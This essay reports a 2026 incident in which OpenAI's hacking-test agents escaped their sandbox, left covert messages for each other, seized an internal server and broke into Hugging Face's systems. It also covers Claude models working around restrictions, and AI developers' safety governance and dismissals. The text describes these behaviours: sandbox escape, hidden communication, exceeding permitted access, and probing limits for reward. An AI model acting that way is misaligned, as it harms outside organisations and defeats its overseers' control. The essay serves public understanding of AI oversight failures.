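Hugging Face runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep them away from its internal systems and the internet. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

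OpenAI published a technical report on the incident that August. It is the main source for what staff saw and did, and the table below is based on it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test using an improvised message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
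| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal server | Took the server offline the same day |
| 7 July | A rebuilt server, with the known flaws blocked | Resumed the cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | No alert that OpenAI has reported, while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | Let the tests continue |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert |

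The sighting in May is the least well explained. OpenAI does not say which team saw the agents, whether its members told anyone, or what they thought they were seeing. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI knew of the internet access as early as late May, though perhaps only a few people there did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of the company, writes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the team decided not to interfere and not to tell senior staff. That may be true, but the technical report does not establish that anyone made a decision. The team may instead have assumed that somebody else was dealing with it, or reported it to someone who did nothing.

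OpenAI was still training models while agents had a message board and a way onto the internet, and the research model went through some of its training in that period. On 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server, agents running this model found a new way to leave messages for each other. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the model had probed its surroundings beyond the permitted limits more and more often, and had sometimes earned a reward for doing so.

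When a manager at the chemical plant overlooks a shortened pressure test, only the crew learns from it. If an AI developer leaves a loophole open during training, the model can also learn to use it, and closing the loophole does not remove the habit. A delay of a few weeks in fixing a problem can therefore do more lasting damage in AI training than in most other hazardous work.

On 27 June a security alert led responders to the agents. The responders worked out that the activity came from ExploitGym, and that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. Hacking agents are supposed to scan networks, so somebody who traces a suspicious scan to a hacking test may well feel relieved, which may help explain the on-call staff's advice. But the sandbox was supposed to keep agents away from OpenAI's internal systems, and these agents had got further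 than it should have allowed. They had also gained administrator access on the evening of 26 June. Responders found evidence of that access on 5 July, after a week of heavy use by the agents had made the server crash. A more thorough search on 27 June would probably have turned up some of it.

OpenAI acted much faster on 5 July. Staff took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the next day they reported the flaw to the company that makes the server's software. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

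The leaders who handled the outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Responders had identified it only eight days earlier, and the information had not reached the people deciding whether it was safe to restart. Rebuilding the server wiped the board, but nobody was trying to stop the agents from communicating. Staff treated the episode as an ordinary security flaw to be patched before work resumed, much as shuttle managers had treated foam damage as something to repair between flights.

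Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, and staff did not find evidence connecting the agents with Hugging Face until 20 July. Without the activity that triggered the alert, OpenAI might have learned of the breach from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of OpenAI's server.

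OpenAI didn't notice anything wrong until six days after the breach ended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the company's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had mostly used it on coding agents inside the company, not on research and testing. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI built this version knowing what the agents had done.

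Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported experts' view that the models involved in the breach may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy was supposed to require a temporary halt. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, four days after it made the incident public, but by then it had strong reasons to stop whether or not its policy required it.

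### Warnings from employees

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by e-mail that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a September 2026 New York Times article. The reporters had seen messages from the exchange. Two employees also told them that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

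OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development to strengthen security in research and testing.

This is the closest thing in the public record to a leader openly choosing speed over a safety measure that staff had asked for. It is a little like the case of the director of operations who told his fighter squadron to fly what it had. The employees also identified the right weakness, since poor monitoring is the main reason OpenAI took so long to notice the breach. But the published account leaves out exactly what monitoring the employees wanted and which executives replied. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype with no release date, so an argument about launch schedules may have concerned other models.

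The Times also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives readers a reason to be careful but does not make the e-mails any less real. The employees spoke anonymously, and open criticism may be risky at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts that the company dismissed the three in 2026 for mishandling information, though they believe it was for their safety advocacy.

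Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to a November 2026 report carried by The Indian Express. Staff took these complaints to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after an outsider had hacked into the company.

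OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security because it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. It also said it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. In August a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

Most of these complaints were about spies and thieves getting in, whereas the breach of Hugging Face began with models getting out. A company can guard against the first danger and still neglect the second, so years of complaints about espionage are only indirect evidence that leaders ignored the danger from their own models. More relevantly, three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes used for testing new models, and that employees often modified these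 tools without checking whether the changes had created vulnerabilities. They were still concerned about outsiders exploiting the vulnerabilities, but a sandbox that isn't regularly checked is unlikely to be much better at keeping a model in. OpenAI said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Outsiders who reported flaws also sometimes received a cool response. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI how they had broken into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. People who report problems notice reactions like this, although one irritable message is weak evidence about a whole company.

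### Did OpenAI tolerate a known problem or fail to recognise a new one?

Staff may have known that agents were breaking the limits and let them continue because stopping them would cause delays. Or they may not have understood that the activity was dangerous, with nobody clearly responsible for noticing. If leaders tolerated the problem, OpenAI mainly needs different priorities at the top. If staff did not recognise it, the company needs better alarms and a named person to decide how to respond to them.

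The executives' reply to the two employees is the strongest evidence of tolerance. The executives had heard about a specific weakness and, by the employees' account, replied by citing a deadline. The decision on 27 June also looks like tolerance, because responders let the test run even though they knew that agents had an improvised message board and were moving through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

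OpenAI had also seen its models ignore limits elsewhere. In September 2026 it disclosed several earlier cases of misconduct and the dates it discovered them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that on 25 May, a day before agents reached the internet through the server, OpenAI discovered that one model had used somebody's exposed access key without permission and another had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source. OpenAI could have suspected sooner from these cases that agents would leave a sandbox to finish a task. But different teams may have found them, and neither case involved agents working together.

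Staff responded very differently when they saw an intruder with administrator access, a familiar emergency in computer security. On 5 July they took the server offline within hours. People who were content to let agents do as they liked would have been slower. The agents' notes to each other did not look like any emergency staff had trained for, and some of the earliest were only requests for a missing file. The rules on internet access also varied between workloads, which made it easier to mistake a forbidden connection for a permitted one.

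OpenAI's plans for reform suggest that nobody was clearly responsible for handling the problem. The company wrote that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It promised to specify which teams must respond, to clarify who may pause an activity or approve a restart, and to require a pause when staff cannot quickly rule out a danger. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise points to gaps in monitoring and governance.

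Most of the evidence that staff did not recognise the danger comes from OpenAI's own account. The company faces questions from several state attorneys general, and this explanation suits it better than saying that leaders tolerated the danger. The evidence that they did tolerate it comes mostly from employees who felt ignored. These employees are not neutral either, though they may well have been right.

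The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI's investigators started from the breach and searched backwards for anything connected to it, so their timeline leaves out the odd events that turned out to be harmless. Suppose hacking tests set off 100 alerts a year like the one on 27 June, and one of them comes before a serious breach. On-call staff who always let the test continue would be right 99 times, and they would come to believe that such alerts are harmless. OpenAI has not published the number of similar alerts, so outsiders cannot tell how unusual this one was.

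Even so, those 99 harmless alerts would not justify continuing, because stopping a test might delay work by a day, while letting the wrong one continue could lead to an attack on another company or a hospital. Some of the problems were also visible at the time. OpenAI had justified switching off the models' safeguards by saying that the sandbox would contain them. That justification no longer held once agents were moving through the network, regardless of what anyone thought of the message board. In the terms used earlier for managed exceptions, the precaution had failed, and the exception should have been suspended until someone restored the precaution.

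OpenAI had apparently not made this a written rule, since it is only now developing formal triggers for escalating such behaviour. If so, the on-call staff made a poor judgement on a matter the rules left open, rather than taking a shortcut in the strict sense. The Chernobyl crew made the same kind of mistake when they ran the reactor at low power. If a company has not decided in advance what should stop a test, whoever is on duty has to decide, and they may not feel entitled to interrupt other people's work.

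The most likely explanation is that leaders tolerated weak monitoring, which made it harder for everyone else to recognise the danger. If the Times is right, executives knew about the gap and accepted it to save time. The on-call staff and the incident leaders then had to make decisions with poor information and unclear authority. Their least excusable decision was probably to restart the tests on 7 July. By then OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of one of its own servers, but it resumed the tests without first finding out what else the agents had been doing. This decision also did not have to be made quickly in the middle of the night. The behaviour of the team that saw the agents in May could fit either explanation.

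Better evidence exists, but only inside OpenAI. The on-call log from 27 June might show whether anyone mentioned a deadline, and the team's messages from May would show whether it tried to warn anybody. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to investigate its agents' behaviour, examined only the period from 7 to 13 July. Mowshowitz complains that the technical report omits the employees' reasoning, and this is its most serious gap. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, but it does not explain why they didn't. It says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

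OpenAI has acted more cautiously since. On 20 September another of its models got past the new safeguards and out of a sandbox, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models while it investigated. Even Mowshowitz, in *What Also Happened*, thinks the company now responds much faster and takes these events seriously. The change may mean that staff had not understood the danger until July, or that leaders had understood it but changed their priorities once the breach drew wide public attention.

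### Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026

In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Google later disclosed a similar case. These accidents at companies with different leaders are evidence that OpenAI's culture does not entirely explain the breach. Kokotajlo told the Times that the breach was in some sense a problem specific to OpenAI, because of its bad security and sloppy training, but added that the other companies were not much better.

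Anthropic published its fullest account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October 2026. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

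In one case in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site's staff marked it as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune that October.

OpenAI noticed that something was wrong six days after the Hugging Face breach ended, and Anthropic took far longer to detect its own incident. The comparison is not quite fair, because a single web form is much harder to spot than hundreds of agents attacking a company's servers. But the two delays have a similar cause, since both companies let models act on real systems without anyone promptly checking what they did. This happened at Anthropic even though it has long presented itself as the more cautious of the two.

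Less is publicly known about what people at Anthropic knew. At OpenAI, staff saw the agents and let the work continue in May and again in June. By contrast, nobody seems to have seen the false tip, which would make it a failure of monitoring rather than tolerance, unless Anthropic's leaders had also heard warnings about the monitoring gap. There may have been such warnings that no newspaper reported.

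No one can rank the two companies by counting their incidents, either. OpenAI has the largest known number, about a dozen by late September, according to the Times. However, a company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, just as builders that report injuries honestly record more of them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Neither company has published how many hours its agents worked, so outsiders can't compare their incident rates.

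In early July OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and restarted within two days. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, including those where nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic's response was safer because it did not depend on having found every flaw. But OpenAI decided before any outside company was known to have been harmed, while Anthropic decided three months after the Hugging Face breach, when the danger was obvious and regulators were paying attention, so it is unclear what Anthropic would have done in OpenAI's place on 5 July.

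The suspension may also cause tests to miss how a model behaves in ordinary use, because many tasks that customers give to agents involve the internet. Anthropic's researchers will presumably want live access back at some point, perhaps shortly before a launch. Someone will then have to decide whether the monitoring has become good enough to allow it.

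## What safety staff at AI developers can stop, and what happens when they object

At most large AI developers, senior executives make the final decision to train, test or release a model. Safety staff examine the model and recommend what to do, but few can stop its training, testing or release on their own authority. Their influence also depends on factors that no published framework covers, such as whether their team survives the next reorganisation and what happens to colleagues who object.

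### Who decides whether a model goes ahead

OpenAI's main internal check is its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs and can advise approving a release, running more tests or adding protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the group cannot stop a release itself.

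The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. There is no publicly known case of it doing so. Its members are directors who don't run the company day to day, so they can act only on problems that somebody brings to them.

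Anthropic gives a safety official more power, at least on paper. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve important decisions about developing and releasing models. The officer and the chief executive together approve the company's risk reports and decide whether plans that depend on those reports can go ahead. The policy's governance section has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the two, and most people would expect the chief executive to win one. The officer may also have another major job. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who took the post in October 2024, was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so he had to check work he helped to lead.

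Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, usually receive the risk report only after the executives have approved it. The board and trust must give explicit approval if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from everyone else's. An extra check makes sense here, because a company in a race can nearly always make that argument. But the executives who want to go ahead will presumably be the ones who decide whether the case depends heavily on it. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic (2026).

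In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required board approval for every model above a certain capability level. They complain that the company still largely assesses itself, although they came to view the new policy more favourably after studying it.

At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves the release of new models, according to Google (2026). Two councils give advice. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by two senior executives, reviews projects against Google's AI principles (Google DeepMind, *Responsibility & Safety*). The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, recommends precautions against the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service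 that tracks companies' terms, DeepMind's safety framework forbids broad release until an internal body has approved a documented safety case. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside analysis of the latest version, calls the new section on governance thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement.

The other three large American developers have published less about who holds which powers. Microsoft's February 2025 framework gives the final decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, and commits the company to pausing if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Meta's framework, from the same month, leaves approval to a group of senior leaders and requires them to stop developing a model whose risk is critical. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework in August 2025 that assigns risks to named owners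 and allows a temporary shutdown in an emergency, but sets up no separate body that can block a release.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Publicly known halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Training pauses in summer and September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and some outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; in some cases the board and trust must approve | Training pause in summer 2026; live internet access suspended in tests that October |
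| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council | Launch Review forum | Presumably Google's senior management | None |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance | Presumably the chief executive and board | None |
| Meta | Research and product leads | A group of senior leaders | Presumably the chief executive | None |
| xAI | Named risk owners | No separate body | Presumably Musk | Grok's text replies switched off for a few days in July 2025, after antisemitic posts |

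Most of these powers apply to the release of a model. They would have done little to prevent the breach of Hugging Face, because the model behind most of it was never meant for release. The on-call staff could have stopped that test in June, but they seem to have had no clear instructions about when to do so.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced such instructions after the breach. Automated monitors now watch a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and its use of tools during training and testing. If something looks worrying, they are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, such as a model apparently crossing a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If these teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

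If everyone keeps to these times, a dangerous test should stop within about an hour of the monitors detecting something. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI's new rule also requires staff who want to continue a test to show that the alert was false, so anyone who is still unsure after half an hour has a good reason to stop. NASA's engineers, by contrast, had to prove that Columbia's wing was dangerously damaged.

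If applied properly, the rule would probably have stopped the hacking test on 27 June, because the alert that day was real. But the responders had traced it to a known test, and a tired engineer can easily treat an alert with a known cause as a false alarm. The rule will work only if staff distinguish between the two.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes OpenAI's pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own account, people are expected to order it. The company said in August that it was still working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds to the alert. According to Nolan, Anthropic has built a system that blocks anything resembling an escape attempt, ends the task and then alerts a person. This means staff don't have to risk annoying a colleague by stopping the task themselves, although somebody still has to decide whether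 to restart it.

OpenAI has also promised to define decision rights, meaning who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The right to approve a restart may matter most. The teams paged include researchers, who may want to resume their experiment, and the 30-minute rule does not settle whose decision stands if they and the safety staff disagree about restarting.

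### The training pause of summer 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and OpenAI's agents had picked up some of their bad habits there. The company used the pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

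Immediately after the breach, OpenAI also halted the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI reported great cost and delay. It also estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, a large amount for a company that is always short of it.

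Fortune (2026) and other outlets covered the announcement, but the details come from OpenAI, which had strong reasons to appear careful that August. The pause still almost certainly happened. Many researchers would have known if their training runs had never stopped, and some employees were already telling reporters unflattering things about the company.

The pause is weaker evidence that safety staff have authority. OpenAI does not say who proposed it, who ordered it, or whether the Safety Advisory Group was involved. Agents had broken into another company and the break-in had already been widely reported, so executives might have stopped the training even without safety staff.

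OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it had not yet released, is the better evidence. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking ability, the highest in its framework, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI then required extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. The company held up its own work because of what a model could do, rather than harm it had already done. But it made the finding less than three weeks after disclosing the breach, when caution was unusually easy to defend.

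Anthropic announced around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable slowdowns, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

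Both companies can evidently stop expensive work when their leaders want to. No AI developer is publicly known to have halted a major training run because its safety staff objected, when its executives disagreed with the objection. Such cases may have gone unreported, since a company would have little reason to publicise an argument that ended quietly.

### Teams that companies dissolved

A safety team needs computing power to study large models, much as NASA's safety staff needed money for tests. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

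The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into other research groups. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts Leike's complaints that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported at the time that it had never received its promised share of compute and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests.

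OpenAI promised the team 20% of its 2023 computing power, which people have often misremembered as a fifth of everything the company had. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of it in the later years. But if Leike and Fortune's sources are right, the team was short of computing power even by this more modest reading. If executives could hold back computing power while the team was asking for it, the team didn't really have a separate budget.

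Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, estimated in August of that year that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months, according to Fortune (2024). This is one critic's estimate, and it doesn't account for anyone who joined.

In February 2026, OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, whose purpose it had described as keeping its AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that the company gave the team's members other roles and made its leader "chief futurist". The closure is hard to interpret. If the members continued their safety work within teams that build models, they may have become more useful, but they may also have started reporting to managers who have launch dates to meet.

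The same month, The Verge reported former employees' claims that xAI no longer had a functioning safety team. Musk replied that safety is everyone's job. Paul O'Neill said something similar at Alcoa, but he also held the heads of its businesses accountable to him for injuries, and there is little public evidence that xAI does anything comparable. A few weeks earlier, xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale before the company restricted the feature. A separate safety team might not have prevented this. But if the former employees are right and safety was nobody's main job, it is unclear who would have had the time to test the feature properly or the authority to delay it.

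Dissolving a safety team usually removes a fairly senior leader who could argue with the heads of research and product. It also makes the resources for safety work harder for outsiders to track, though it doesn't always reduce the attention a company gives to safety. After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, nobody outside the company could easily check what share of its computing power went to the same work.

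### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

At the end of September or start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR's inquiry into it. The fullest account of the dispute is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

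The dispute began with a technical question about monitoring AI models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misconduct. Over the summer some researchers worried that companies would develop designs that reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for how companies could avoid this. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel, and by August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed their proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, after OpenAI had authorised the conversation.

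On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

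All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately.

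OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed by The Indian Express (2026), the company cited a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the e-mail in itself, which leaves its actual objection unclear.

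The researchers had published the letter on 8 October. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they addressed it to OpenAI's board, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its models' reasoning readable, continue working with outside assessors and protect open discussion. OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations.

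OpenAI had a legitimate reason to keep its model designs secret, because they are valuable to competitors. Anthropic also did not let its staff share model designs with METR when it gave the non-profit "employee-like access" that autumn. If the researchers passed on such details without permission, most companies would have dismissed them, however good their motives. OpenAI had also tolerated their criticism for some time. Mowshowitz quotes a public post in which Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

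But OpenAI has not published a specific example of what the researchers mishandled, and the researchers say it has not given them one in writing. They had also been pressing the company on the subject of the leak. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president responsible for safety research, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. The dismissals removed three people who had repeatedly caused trouble for executives.

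A third possible explanation is that the investigators may have sincerely reached the wrong conclusion. A company looking for a leak naturally starts with the employees who talk most to outsiders, and at an AI developer these include the safety staff who work with auditors. Disappearing messages look suspicious to an investigator, though Korbak calls them ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni later said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia".

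The public record is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The most useful missing evidence is how OpenAI treats people who break the same rules but have never criticised it. If dozens of employees discussed work on Signal with disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the rule was probably a pretext, even if the three did break it. If the company regularly dismisses people for this, its account is much more believable. OpenAI's internal investigation should also show what, if anything, the researchers disclosed.

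The reasons for two earlier dismissals are no clearer. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said the company had told him his security memo to the board was a major reason for his dismissal, which OpenAI denied.

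One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That looks less likely now, because later in October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which staff from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of what it could publish.

### Why the dismissals matter even if they were justified

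If a researcher at OpenAI found a flaw in a sandbox while METR's staff were asking about sandboxes, the easiest thing would be to say nothing and let somebody else bring it up. If the company dismissed the three for their views, the researcher would have an obvious reason to keep quiet. Even if it dismissed them for mishandling secrets, the researcher would not know what the three did wrong, and could not be sure that describing the flaw to METR was safe.

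If nobody explains a punishment, staff have to guess at the reason. OpenAI wrote that it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal and partly protects the people it dismisses. But the three had asked for the reasons in public, so their privacy was little reason to withhold them.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey that would test it. Mowshowitz notes that current OpenAI employees did not comment publicly on the affair. They may have been afraid, but they may also have believed the company or thought it unwise to discuss a personnel dispute online.

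OpenAI could reduce the damage without admitting fault. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. The rules could list which subjects staff may discuss, which they may not, and whom to ask about the rest, so that an employee could later prove a conversation was allowed. The Safety and Security Committee could also review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect. The committee would see evidence that the public cannot, and employees would know that someone outside management had examined it.

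### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, also protects some employees who report risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

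An employee who sues under SB 53 over punishment for a report has a fairly strong position. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If a developer dismissed a tester for poor work a month after the tester reported a dangerous model, it would need records of the poor work from before the report.

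However, the law has large gaps. It excludes contractors and covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who discovers a problem may not be protected. It also does not cover disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak's conversations with METR would therefore not be protected, although some of the concerns the three researchers raised with their superiors might be.

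The threshold for harm is also high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A court might accept that the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring reasonably feared something that large, or it might decide that they had identified an ordinary weakness in computer security. An employee cannot know in advance how a court would rule, and warnings are usually most useful before anyone can say how bad the result would be.

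A company that breaks its own safety policy does not always break the law either. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it, but a company can keep that document separate from its more ambitious promises. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal obligations. Someone who reports that the company has ignored a voluntary promise may have to rely on the company's goodwill.

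Anthropic has promised that staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. At least one of the people who receive these reports is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a report about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation and to tell the board about reports every quarter. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, pointed out that an earlier version of this procedure covered only breaches of that policy and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published.

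Contracts can also silence people. Kokotajlo gave up his shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise the company after he left. OpenAI abandoned this kind of non-disparagement agreement in 2024 after the practice became public, and Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

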